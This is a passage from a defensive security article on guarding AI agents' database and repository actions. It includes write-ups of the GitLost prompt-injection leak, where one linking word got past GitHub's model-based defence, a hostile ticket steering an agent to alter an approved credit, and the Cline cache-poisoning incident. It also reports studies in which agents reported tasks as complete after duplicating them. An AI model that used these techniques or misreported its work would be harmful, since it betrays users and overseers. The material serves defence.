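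The repair was slow to reach users. A researcher first reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's release. Datadog found it independently and reported it with a patch on 1 April 2025, and the software company Zed Industries repaired its own copy on 9 April. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but didn't publish a repaired package. In August 2025, people were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week.

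OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a database of software vulnerabilities, describes another server with the same problem. It treated a query as read-only if it began with SELECT, the SQL command for reading data, even though other statements could follow. In September 2026, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that hostile content could get past the read-only check in Amazon's own PostgreSQL server for agents. On databases that customers ran themselves, the attacker might then be able to run commands on the machine hosting the database.

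For another flaw in the same server, AWS (2026) calls a dedicated role with minimal privileges the strongest control, because the database then enforces the boundary for every query. A session can't remove this restriction the way it can end its own read-only transaction, because it can't give its role a right that the role lacks.

Datadog acknowledges that agents often need open-ended tools, because nobody can list in advance every question a person might ask of a database. This is a good argument for allowing general reads under a read-only role, but a weak one for allowing general writes. The company has no reason to let the agent send arbitrary queries to a script that runs as `billing_writer`. A script that accepted them would have no amount field to check against the £50 ceiling. Even general reads carry a risk if the agent can also publish what it finds.

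### GitLost

In July 2026, the AI security company Noma Security showed that an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows could leak a private repository through a comment the agent was allowed to post. Noma called the finding GitLost. It tested the attack on its own repositories, not a customer's, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026).

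The workflow started whenever someone assigned an issue in a public repository. The agent read the issue's title and text and replied with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Noma opened an issue that looked like a sales executive's follow-up to a meeting and included, among ordinary questions, a request for the contents of README files, the short introductions that most repositories have. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the agent fetched one README from a public repository and one from a private repository, then posted both publicly. The private file held only a line or two of test text, but the agent could presumably have copied a more valuable file the same way.

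MCP Directory's *GitLost* examined the files Noma published and found a configuration that was cautious in most respects. The workflow declared only read permissions, the only change the agent could request was a single comment, and the server that read GitHub for the agent was in read-only mode. But that server used a separate token, to which Noma had given wider access, and the agent reached the private repository through it.

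The comment passed the request checks because commenting was an enabled operation, the body was well formed, and it was the only comment, posted to the issue that had started the workflow. A README contains nothing that text cleaning would remove. The guard on writes restricted which action the agent could take but not the content, so the write job worked correctly and published private text.

GitHub also had defences meant to recognise such a request, but Noma got past them by adding one linking word, which made the question about the private file look like the next item of an existing task. Accounts differ on which defence failed. Expert Insights says the model itself refused the instruction when it stood alone but followed it once the word was added. MCP Directory attributes the failure to the separate detection job. In either case, a small change of wording defeated a defence that relied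 on a model to interpret the text.

### Product, configuration or read access

GitHub said little in public. When the story broke, The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had known Noma would publish, hadn't answered The Register's questions, and hadn't added Noma's proposed warning about sharing keys between repositories to its documentation. *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, by the security vendor Kiteworks, later reported that GitHub had updated its documentation and that Noma considered the design flaw still open. Neither account mentions a code change in response.

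GitHub seems to place responsibility on developers, since its existing guidance advises them to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible. One commenter on Noma's demonstration quoted that advice to criticize the researchers. Other commenters argued that Noma had caused the leak itself by creating the broad token and giving it to the agent. On the forum Hacker News, another critic compared the set-up to letting an ordinary automated job with access to secrets run on code that anyone can submit.

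MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to create the condition it demonstrates, and that the useful question is how many organisations have created that condition by accident. It guesses that many have, because one token for the whole organisation is more convenient than one for each repository. That seems plausible, but nobody has published a count.

In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Sasi Levi, who led the research, attributes the flaw to the combination of an agent's access to sensitive data, its exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out, which he notes some people call the "lethal trifecta". Willison had already used that phrase in *GitHub MCP Exploited* in May 2025, when two other researchers also used an issue in a public repository to make an agent leak private information, in that case through GitHub's official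 MCP server.

The agent's read access to private repositories was the decisive fault. If the token had covered only the public repository, the same issue, model and linking word would have produced a comment containing nothing private. Noma's configuration granted that access, so the critics are right about the immediate cause. But the product is also partly to blame, because it let a workflow that strangers could trigger read private repositories and comment publicly, and relied on a model to keep private data out of the comments. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology consultant quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), observes that a private repository was safe only while every reader was a human employee of the company.

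A product can block the combination of private reads and public writes without understanding any text. If an agent has read from a private repository during a run, the write job can refuse to publish the agent's output anywhere public. This would block some harmless comments, but no choice of words would get around it.

GitHub's October 2026 specification describes a similar restriction. It lists private-to-public exposure as a threat and, by default, limits what private workflows can send to public places. The compiler's strict mode rejects any attempt to turn this limit off. GitHub doesn't say whether the restriction is a response to GitLost. The default refers to private workflows, but Noma's workflow ran in a public repository with a token that could access a private one, so it isn't clear that the rule would have stopped that leak.

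The subscription company has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its broker controls what the agent can change, but not what it can read. If the agent can search every customer's tickets while it answers ticket 9917, a hostile message could make it copy another customer's address into the reply. The agent could also leak the address through the `reason` field, if the company prints reasons on customers' statements. The £50 ceiling doesn't prevent either leak. While the agent works on ticket 9917, it should be able to read only the records of account 4182.

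## Tying an approval to one exact action

Some requests pass every rule but still need someone's judgement, such as a £60 credit to apologise for an outage. The company's script therefore waits for a manager to approve any credit above £50. The script acts some time after the manager approves, and in between the request could change or someone could try to use the approval twice.

### When a request should wait

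Each approval takes someone's attention, so the company should require one only for changes that are large, hard to undo or unusual. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that requires approval when an amount passes a threshold, a recipient is new or an action is destructive. It also requires approval again once a user's changes within ten minutes pass five in number or $200 in total, so an agent can't avoid approval by splitting a large payment into small ones. The paper warns against skipping approval just because the agent claims that a user asked for the action. In one test of the gateway, that claim was enough to get a change through.

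An approval can come from a person or from a second system, such as a fraud check, but it must meet two conditions. An attacker who controls the agent must not be able to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that runs. A "yes" typed into the agent's own chat fails the first condition, because anyone who can write in that chat can give it. At the subscription company, managers approve credits on the staff page under their own logins, and only that page's database role can add rows to the `approvals` table.

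European rules for remote payments already hold banks to a version of the second condition. Banks must link the code a payer enters to the amount and the payee, and a change to either makes the code invalid.

### What the approver sees

The manager should see the effect that the script has worked out from the request and the company's records:

```text
Credit:   £60.00
To:       account 4182, M. Osei
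Ticket:   9917, opened by account 4182
Reason:   outage (chosen by the agent)
Earlier credits to this account: 1
```

An agent's summary is a poor substitute for the actual call. In one of Kodathala and colleagues' examples, a user wants a report emailed to their boss, but the compromised agent adds a hidden second recipient and describes only the first. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All approved the email when they read the agent's description, and all refused it when they read a card that the gateway had built from the call.

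Across 23 hostile requests, the models caught 30% when they read descriptions and 98% when they read cards. With the cards, they refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The experiment had no human participants, so it doesn't show what a manager would notice.

Even a card built by trusted code can mislead. A sample card in AP2, a payment protocol for agents, showed a name chosen by the merchant, but the payment depended on the merchant's identifier, so two payees could look the same. The company's card avoids this by showing the account number beside the name.

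### From request to spent approval

The mechanism has five steps:

1. The script writes the request in a canonical form, which fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the format of numbers. A published standard, RFC 8785, does this for JSON.
2. It computes a digest of that text, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes. With the common function SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same digest.
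3. The staff page builds the manager's card from the same text. If the manager approves, the page records the digest, the manager's login, an expiry time and a nonce, which is a number used only once.
4. Just before acting, the script reads the request again and recomputes the digest.
5. If the two digests match and the approval is unused and in date, the script marks it as spent and writes the credit in the same transaction.

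For the £60 credit, the canonical text is:

```json
{"account_id":"4182","amount_gbp":"60.00","reason":"outage","request_id":"5120","ticket_id":"9917","type":"request_credit"}
```

Without a canonical form, two programs could write the same credit differently and get different digests, and the script would refuse a valid approval. Kodathala and colleagues found this problem in Microsoft's approval software for agents, which formats decimal numbers the way Python does. Three of their five sample numbers would have produced a different digest in a program written in another language. Storing amounts as text avoids the problem.

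The field names also keep different requests from producing the same text. If the script joined the account and the amount without them, `4182` with `60.00` and `418` with `260.00` would both become `418260.00`, so approving £60 for one customer would also approve £260 for another.

The last two steps look like this in the database:

```sql
BEGIN;
SELECT * FROM credit_requests WHERE id = 5120 FOR UPDATE;
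-- the script recomputes the digest from this row

UPDATE approvals SET used_at = now()
WHERE nonce = :nonce AND digest = :recomputed
  AND used_at IS NULL AND expires_at > now();
-- if no row changed: ROLLBACK and refuse

-- write the credit, using the values read above
COMMIT;
```

The first statement locks the request, so nobody can change it between the digest check and the payment. As with the daily count of credits, a failed credit also undoes the mark showing that the approval was used, and overlapping runs can't both use the same approval. The nonce distinguishes this approval from any other approval of the same text, such as one that expired before the script used it.

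The system also has to block the action if it can't store the approval. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design record for software that runs agents in a content management system, describes code that logged a warning and carried on when it couldn't store an approval. A destructive call could then run with no record of who had allowed it. In the company's version, the credit can't go through without a stored approval to use up. *ADR-132* also describes a digest that protected only one of the software's interfaces. Like the caller check, the digest check belongs in the code that makes the change.

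Anyone who knows the fields can compute the digest, so the protection comes from controlling who can write to `approvals`. Kodathala and colleagues also have the approver's phone sign the digest, which lets an outsider verify the approval later. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft submitted to the internet's standards body, proposes a portable format for such signed approvals. For credits within one company, restricting writes to the table is probably enough.

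### The same approval for account 7731

The agent's role can only insert rows, so the agent can't alter a request unless another safeguard fails. Suppose a developer later lets `support_agent` update rows so that it can correct typing errors. A manager approves request 5120, for £60 to account 4182. Before the script runs, the agent follows an instruction in another ticket and changes the account in the row to 7731. It also changes the ticket number to one of that customer's tickets, so the request check finds that the ticket and account match.

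If the approval contains only the request number, the script looks up request 5120, finds that a manager approved it, and pays £60 to account 7731. The agent could have changed the amount too. A manager's approval lifts the £50 limit, so the same approval would cover £6,000 unless the company sets a second limit.

If the approval includes the digest, the script recomputes the digest from the altered row and gets a value that doesn't match the approved one. It then refuses the credit and should alert someone, because there is no legitimate reason to change a request after approval.

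Preventing a replay requires a different defence. Suppose the script pays account 4182 correctly, and then a faulty maintenance job sets request 5120 back to "waiting". The digest still matches because the request hasn't changed, so checking it won't prevent a second payment.

| After the approval | Request number only | Digest, but no spent mark | Digest and spent mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The row changes to account 7731 | Pays 7731 | Refuses | Refuses |
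| The paid request returns to the queue | Pays 4182 again | Pays 4182 again | Refuses |

The company's rule of one credit per ticket would probably catch this replay too, but many other operations, such as restarting a server, can legitimately happen twice. The agent might also insert a new row with the same account, amount and ticket. That row would have its own request number and therefore its own digest, so the old approval wouldn't apply to it.

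Many agent frameworks lack these protections by default. Kodathala and colleagues examined the approval features of popular frameworks and could measure in eight cases whether an approved action could change before it ran. Three blocked every change the researchers tried, one blocked some, and four let another party substitute a different action. OpenAI's framework, for example, rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ from the approved ones, while LangGraph runs whatever arguments it finds in the saved state. The audit covers each framework's documented approval feature, and developers can add the missing checks themselves. The researchers built a gateway with such checks, and it stopped altered and replayed calls in their tests.

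In five cases, a used approval worked again after someone restored an earlier copy of the run. Those frameworks keep the record of use in the run's saved state, so restoring an earlier state makes the approval look unused. The company's database doesn't have this problem as long as it holds both the approvals and the balances, because restoring a backup would undo the credit along with the record that the approval was used.

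### Changes outside the digest

A matching digest proves that the request is the same, but the circumstances may have changed. A colleague may have credited the customer by hand while the request was waiting. The script should therefore repeat the request check just before it pays, and approvals should expire within hours.

The approved action can also set off others. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, gave Claude Code permission for one exact command to commit changes to a repository, where a script ran automatically before each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, that script added a file that the approval wasn't meant to cover, although the command hadn't changed. Wang set up the repository to make this possible, so the result doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use. The company would have a similar problem if a database trigger sent the customer a voucher with every credit. The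 manager's card should then mention the voucher.

### CodeAnt's finding in the Claude Code Action

In August 2026 the security company CodeAnt reported that the Claude Code GitHub Action could confuse the event that authorised a run with a later one. A repository maintainer can start the agent by adding a label to an issue. The action checked that the maintainer had write permission and ignored comments posted after the label.

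Jha's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* reports that the two checks relied on different events. The permission check used the event that had started the run. To set the time limit for comments, the action used the newest event in the issue's history with the same label name, whoever had caused it. A person with GitHub's triage role, who can manage labels but can't change code, could create such an event while the run was still starting. This moved the time limit later and let in a comment written after the maintainer's decision. The caller check itself gave the right answer, unlike in the earlier `[bot]` flaw.

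CodeAnt tested this on local copies with fake credentials. The maintainer's task for the agent was to copy a value from the issue's comments into a file. When the later event was present, the agent copied the value from the late comment and pushed the file to the repository. When that event was missing or had a different label name, the late comment was excluded. The comment contained only data, so the attack didn't depend on the agent obeying a hostile instruction. The attack did require a workflow started by a label, a collaborator with the triage role, good timing and a task that used the comments.

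This account comes from CodeAnt, which found the flaw. CodeAnt says it reported the flaw on 5 August, and that Anthropic rated it high, at 7.5 out of 10, on 13 August and paid a bounty the next day. CodeAnt says it knew of no confirmed fix by 24 August.

The failure came from assuming that a label name identifies one event. Jha recommends carrying the original event's identifier through the whole run. If the action has to search the history, it should accept only events by the same person and refuse if more than one matches.

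The company's manager could face a similar problem, since the customer might add to ticket 9917 after the manager reads it. The script could include the number of the ticket's last message in the canonical text, so that any later message would invalidate the approval. But the manager would then have to approve the credit again even if the customer only wrote "thanks", so this check makes more sense for large credits.

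### Approval fatigue

All of this assumes that the manager reads the card. People who see many approval prompts tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%.

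A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands were presumably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may have rejected many because they wanted something else.

Anthropic also tested this directly. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the failure, because most testers did not refuse the command even when they had seen few prompts.

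Anthropic published these results to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. A manager who is responsible for the company's money might be more careful. Still, relying on a manager to catch most bad requests would be unwise, especially in a long queue.

An agent can also create the long queue itself. In the seven frameworks where Kodathala and colleagues could measure it, an agent could make any number of approval requests in a run. Their gateway allows one waiting request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Flooding a simulated approver with requests always succeeded without such limits and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time with them. Kodathala and colleagues assumed the simulated approver's error rates, so these figures are only a rough guide to what a person would do.

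### Fewer prompts and approval by risk

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only tools and edits to files inside the project mostly run without a prompt. A language model acting as a classifier decides on the other actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a similar system that the robotics company Nuro built for itself. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person.

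The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. Willison agrees that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the commands still got through. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but classed the action as one the user had already consented to. For example, it treated a user's instruction to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the repository's history. An approval that names only a request number can similarly cover an action nobody considered. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

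If the subscription company set approval by risk level, it could issue credits up to £50 automatically, require one manager's approval above that, and require two managers' approval above, say, £500. The right thresholds depend partly on volume, because a manager can study five requests a day but probably not 200.

A preview can help the company estimate that volume before it goes live. GitHub's *Staged Mode* describes a setting for Agentic Workflows in which the agent runs as usual, but the write job lists the full text of every issue, comment or pull request it would have created, without making any changes. Developers can turn it on for one type of operation, such as pull requests, and let the others run normally. GitHub considers manual approval a bottleneck that defeats the purpose of automation, and lists staged mode as a way for people to review an agent's output before it takes effect.

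GitHub recommends previewing a workflow on real events, adjusting it until the output looks right, and then switching staged mode off. But the agent's next run may produce different requests, so a good preview is evidence about the configuration and isn't approval of any particular change. To let managers approve credits from a preview, the company would have to store the previewed requests and run exactly those, checking each against the digest the manager approved.

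## Running the approved action

Once a request passes the checks, the guarded script obtains a credential, makes the change, records the result and replies to the agent. Most problems at this stage come from an interruption between two of these steps, or from files the agent left where a privileged program will use them.

### A credential for one kind of action

Under requirement AR3, "permission minimization", GitHub requires each write job to request only the permissions its operations need. A job that creates issues gets `issues: write` but not `pull-requests: write`. In GitHub's notation:

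permissions(job) = minimal_set(operations(job))

This requirement is less strict for jobs that perform more types of operation. A job that creates issues and merges pull requests needs both permissions, so it can hold both and still satisfy AR3. A bug in the code for issues could then affect merges. GitHub recommends splitting jobs by type of operation but doesn't require it. Developers can also assign a separate GitHub App to an operation, so that the code for comments gets a token that can't start other workflows.

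At the subscription company, `billing_writer` should have rights only on the tables that a credit touches. If the company later lets the agent request cancellations, it should create a second role and a second script instead of widening the existing ones.

AR3 limits what a credential can do but not how long it lasts. The password for `billing_writer` works until someone changes it, so a stolen copy stays useful. If an outside service held the balances, the script could request a token that permits only credits and expires after five minutes.

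Token expiry stops new requests but may not stop one that the script has already sent. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* that some services check authority when they accept a request and others when they carry it out. A service that checks on acceptance may complete a credit after the token has expired, and the script can't promise to cancel it.

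### How £40 becomes £80

Suppose an outside service does hold the balances. The script sends the £40 credit and the service pays it, but the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The script times out without confirmation of the payment. If it tries again, the customer gets £80 instead of £40.

A timeout can mean that the request never arrived, that the service carried it out and the reply was lost, or that the request is still on its way. Looking up the account before retrying works in the first two cases but not the third. There, the lookup finds no credit, the script sends a second request, and the account is credited twice once the original arrives.

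*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured duplicate actions in 25,930 runs of agents against simulated services. When only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before retrying. When the request was still in transit, they duplicated it in 56% of runs.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time T when its first request never executes. To do so, it must resend the request by time T. Now suppose the first request does execute, but only after a delay longer than T + λ, where λ is the time a new record takes to show up in a lookup. Until it resends, the agent sees the same evidence in both cases, so it resends in both, and in the second case the action happens twice.

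Waiting longer before checking works if the service guarantees a maximum delay, but few services do. In a test with delays of up to two hours, Li had agents wait an hour before checking. They still duplicated the action in 16% of runs, and the average run took 50 minutes.

The better remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the request. The service carries out the request for each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result, so the script can safely resend until it gets a reply. When Li changed the simulated services to accept a key with every write, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In all the remaining duplicates, the agent had either made its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry.

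The service has to store the key and the effect in one step. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a draft protocol that adds a payment to the total spent before it sends the reply. If the reply is lost, a retry can count the payment again. The proposed repair records the key, the cost and the result together.

In the company's actual design, the balances are in the same database as the requests, so a transaction can do this:

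```sql
-- Wrong: a second attempt pays again
UPDATE balances SET amount = amount + 40.00
WHERE account_id = 4182;

-- Right: credits.request_id is unique, so a repeat fails
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO credits (request_id, account_id, amount)
VALUES (5093, 4182, 40.00);
UPDATE balances SET amount = amount + 40.00
WHERE account_id = 4182;
COMMIT;
```

If the script crashes before the commit, neither change remains. If it crashes afterwards, the next run finds that request 5093 already has a credit. The script should then compare the account and amount with the stored ones, because a repeated key with different contents means there is a bug or someone has altered the request.

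### Choosing the identifier

The request number prevents duplicates when the script retries, but not when the agent does. The reply to the agent's insert into `credit_requests` can also get lost. If the agent then inserts the row again, the database gives the second row a new number, and the script processes the two rows as separate requests.

The identifier therefore has to exist before the agent's first attempt, and the program around the model should create it, because models can't be relied on to reuse a key. In two of Li's late-request cases, the agent made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding `-retry1` to the old one, and both cases ended in a duplicate.

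Some designs compute the key from the request. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) hashes the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a time window. But a retry just after the window ends gets a new key, and two separate requests with the same contents inside one window get the same key. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key from chosen input fields and, by default, returns the stored result for any repeat within 24 hours, so a later retry would run again. The company allows only one credit per ticket, so for credits it can use the ticket number and the type of operation as the key, with a unique constraint on those two fields that never expires.

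The agent's saved state is a bad place to keep the key or to mark approvals as used. In a case from *Safe to Resume?* (2026), a payment went through, but the run stopped before the framework recorded it, so the restored run paid again under the same approval. In *ACRFence* (2026), agents restored from a saved state duplicated their action in all 10 trials, and in none of 10 trials without a restore. A restored agent can issue the payment with a new reference, which a payment service would treat as a new payment.

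### Requests that half succeed

Suppose the script also emails the customer about the credit. If it sends the email first and the transaction then fails, the database undoes the credit but the script can't recall the email, so the customer expects money they didn't receive. The script should instead store the email as a row in the same transaction, and a separate process should send it after the commit.

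*Atomix* (2026) describes a travel booking in which a flight hold is refundable, a hotel reservation can be cancelled for a fee, and the confirmation email is irreversible. The safest order puts the irreversible step last. *Cordon* applies this idea to an agent's whole task by holding back irreversible effects until it has checked the complete sequence.

To undo a £40 credit after the commit, the company has to make a £40 debit. The debit needs its own checks and key, and it can time out too. It doesn't erase the credit, since the customer may already have seen or spent the money. For the same reason, Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

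A script could use elaborate planning to decide whether to retry, wait, check or undo, but simpler rules may do just as well. Zhu and colleagues compared a planner that looked several steps ahead with three simpler controllers in 37 simulated failure cases, and each completed 28 tasks. The planner saved only a few units of simulated fees. For credits, the script could resend the request with the same key and, if it still gets no clear answer, mark the outcome as unknown and ask a person. Zhu and colleagues also keep unknown outcomes separate from successes and failures.

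GitHub's write job carries out each operation completely or not at all, but a batch can partly succeed because one failure doesn't stop the other operations. Adding a label twice does no harm, but GitHub lists creating issues and comments among the operations that aren't safe to repeat, so running a half-finished batch again could post some comments twice. Only people with the admin or maintain role can replay a run's requests through GitHub's maintenance workflow.

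### Files that the agent leaves behind

A privileged job may have sound code of its own and still run something the agent wrote. This can happen whenever the job uses material from a place the agent can write to:

| Material | Mistaken assumption | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Build script | The job builds only reviewed code | Keep credentials out of jobs that run unreviewed code |
| Dependency | Installing a package only copies files | Turn off install scripts and fix exact versions |
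| Cache | Only trusted jobs have written to it | Don't restore caches in jobs that hold credentials |
| File name | A name is only text | Pass it as a value, never as part of a command |
| Git settings | Looking at a repository runs none of its code | Use only commands that can't start other programs |

The company could run into the first two problems when it updates the script itself. If a deployment job holds the billing key and installs packages that a coding agent chose, a package's install script could read the key even if nobody has changed the guarded script. In June 2026, GitHub announced that version 12 of npm, the JavaScript package manager, would turn install scripts off by default. GitHub also changed its standard checkout step to block unreviewed code from outsiders in commonly exploited situations, unless a developer explicitly allows it.

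Git settings can name programs for git to run, so GitHub lets its gateway search the agent's workspace only with git commands that run no programs from the repository. The write job also recalculates the metadata of files the agent asks to upload instead of accepting the agent's version.

### Cline's nightly release

In the Cline incident of February 2026, the shared material was a cache. On 21 December 2025, the makers of Cline, which developers install in their editors, added a workflow in which Claude sorted new issues in their public repository. Rizwan (2026) explains for the company in *Post-mortem* that anyone could start this agent by opening an issue, and that it could run shell commands. Its permissions looked modest. It could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't push code and didn't hold the tokens for publishing Cline's software.

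GitHub Actions caches downloaded packages so that jobs don't have to fetch them again. Every workflow on a repository's default branch could write to the same cache, even if its developer had never set up caching. Cline's nightly release job restored packages from this cache while holding the publishing tokens. If a stranger got the agent to run code, that code could leave altered packages in the cache, and the nightly job would run them.

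Cline's nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the weakness, explains why in *Clinejection*. The two editor marketplaces tied each token to a publisher instead of to one extension, and Cline used a single npm package for both the nightly and regular versions of its command-line tool.

Khan reported the weakness privately on 1 January. He tried to reach Cline by other routes until 7 February but received only a ticket number, and he published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

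Cline then deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every token.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. Cline found that it differed from the previous version only in its version number and an install script that added OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program. Cline released a clean version about eight hours later and revoked the right token. It then checked every release since 21 December and found no other unauthorised version.

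Neither account establishes who took the token or how. Khan noticed failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that matched known signs of a tampered cache, so somebody may have got in before he published. He considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but couldn't confirm it.

Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent and stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It publishes to npm without long-lived tokens and tests that revoked credentials no longer work.

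Since June, GitHub has also limited runs that outsiders can trigger to read-only access to the default branch's cache, according to its *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026). This would have blocked the path in Cline's case, but the rule depends on what triggered a run, not on whose text the run reads. Scheduled runs can still write to the cache, so an agent that sorts the day's issues every night could presumably still pass on a stranger's code.

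npm now also offers staged publishing, in which a new version waits until a person approves it with a second login factor. A stolen token can then only request a release, which is the same protection that the company gets from an insert-only role.

Cline's npm releases now carry a signed record of the source commit and workflow run that produced them. The record helps users recognise a version published with a stolen token, but it doesn't reveal a tampered build. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* describes another cache attack, in which the signed record was accurate because the tampering happened inside the official build.

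### Four levels of cache memory

GitHub Agentic Workflows has a similar store called cache memory, a folder in which an agent can keep files from one run to the next. A run that has read a stranger's issue could leave a false note there for a more trusted run to find. GitHub therefore separates the folder's contents into four levels, from most to least trusted:

1. `merged`, for content that people have reviewed and merged into the default branch
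2. `approved`, for pull requests that reviewers have approved
3. `unapproved`, for open pull requests without approval
4. `none`, for workflows whose developer hasn't set a trust policy

A run can read files from its own level and from higher levels, but it writes only to its own. To enforce this, GitHub keeps a git branch for each level inside the folder. Before the agent starts, a set-up step switches to the run's branch and merges in the higher ones, keeping their version in any conflict. After the run, another step saves the changes to the run's branch. The agent sees only ordinary files. The cache's name includes the level and a short digest of the trust policy, so after a policy change the old cache normally no longer matches.

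GitHub made two exceptions for older caches, and both weaken the separation. Files from before the change have no recorded level, and GitHub acknowledges that using them blindly would give no security guarantee. But the set-up step must import any such files it finds as `merged`, the highest level, although `none` would be safer. The other exception is the last entry in the list of cache names that a run tries. This entry is just `memory-`, which matches caches from every level. The branches inside still keep the levels apart, but GitHub concedes that a compromised runner could alter them directly. GitHub plans to remove the entry in a future major version.

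Even without these exceptions, the levels restrict who can write a note but don't ensure that the note is true. If the company's support agent keeps notes, storing each customer's notes in a separate folder would stop one customer's ticket from influencing another's credit.

### What the agent gets back

A database error can reveal a query, a file path or a password, so the script shouldn't pass errors on unchanged. When the gateway can't find the repository an agent requested, GitHub's error message includes the repository's name and how to fix the problem, but no file paths or credentials. The company could log the full error and give the agent a short code.

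Detailed refusals can also reveal facts about other customers. If the script returned different codes for an account that doesn't exist and an account that doesn't match the ticket, an attacker could write a ticket that gets the agent to find out which account numbers are in use. The script should return the same code in both cases. The £50 limit is less sensitive because it still applies even if an attacker knows it.

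A successful result can carry a prompt injection. If the script reports the name on the credited account, and the customer has entered an instruction as their name, the agent will read that instruction. Filtering the name would only partly solve the problem, as GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* also acknowledges. The script can avoid this by returning only fixed words and values it has checked, such as `paid 40.00`.

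The script needs to be able to return "unknown" as well as "paid" and "refused", so that the agent doesn't guess the outcome. Li found that agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated an action. This is another reason to have the script, not the agent, post the outcome on the ticket.

### Keeping a log

For every request, the company's log should record at least the following:

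| Field | Example | What it settles later |
|---|---|---|
| Request | 5093: £40 to account 4182, ticket 9917 | What the agent asked for |
| Decision | Accepted | Whether the script allowed it |
| Rule version | Commit a3f9c2e, limit £50 | Whether the rules of the day permitted it |
| Approver | None needed | Who was responsible for an exception |
| Effect | Credit 88213 | What the company may have to reverse |

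People tend to forget to record the rule version. If someone raised the limit to £500 last week, an investigator who finds a £400 credit needs the rule version to tell whether the script was faulty or the rules allowed the credit.

The effect should also be linked to the evidence behind it. If the company discovers that ticket 9917 was forged, it can find every credit that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, recommends such links so that people can limit the damage from a bad record. Only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back.

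The script should log a successful credit in the same transaction as the payment, so that neither can exist without the other. It should log a refusal in a new transaction after any rollback, because the rollback would erase a record written in the original transaction. When the script calls an outside service, it should log its intention before the call and the outcome afterwards, so that someone can follow up on any call with no logged outcome. The company should also regularly compare the log with the actual balances, because logs can lose records.

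The agent must not be able to write to this log. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the agent could add a false approval or delete records of refused attempts that would reveal the attack. The `support_agent` role should have no rights on the log table, and `billing_writer` should only be able to insert rows, so that a bug in the script can't rewrite earlier entries. The agent's own explanation of a request may still help an investigator, but the company should store it separately and treat it as an unverified claim.

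GitHub keeps several logs outside the agent's control. Its firewall records network destinations, a proxy records requests to the language model, and the gateway records tool calls. An investigator can compare these to reconstruct a run, but they cover only the boundaries that someone chose to monitor. In the CVE-2026-45321 attack, an outsider's workflow wrote a cache entry that a release job later restored. trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* found that the decisive step, saving the cache entry, left almost no trace. The company should therefore also log changes to anything the script reads or loads, including its table of limits and its installed packages.

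## What the measurements show

The incidents described so far show how brokers fail, but not how often. Researchers measure this by sending harmful and legitimate actions through a broker and counting how many harmful ones it allows and how many legitimate ones it blocks.

### Jing's 313 cases

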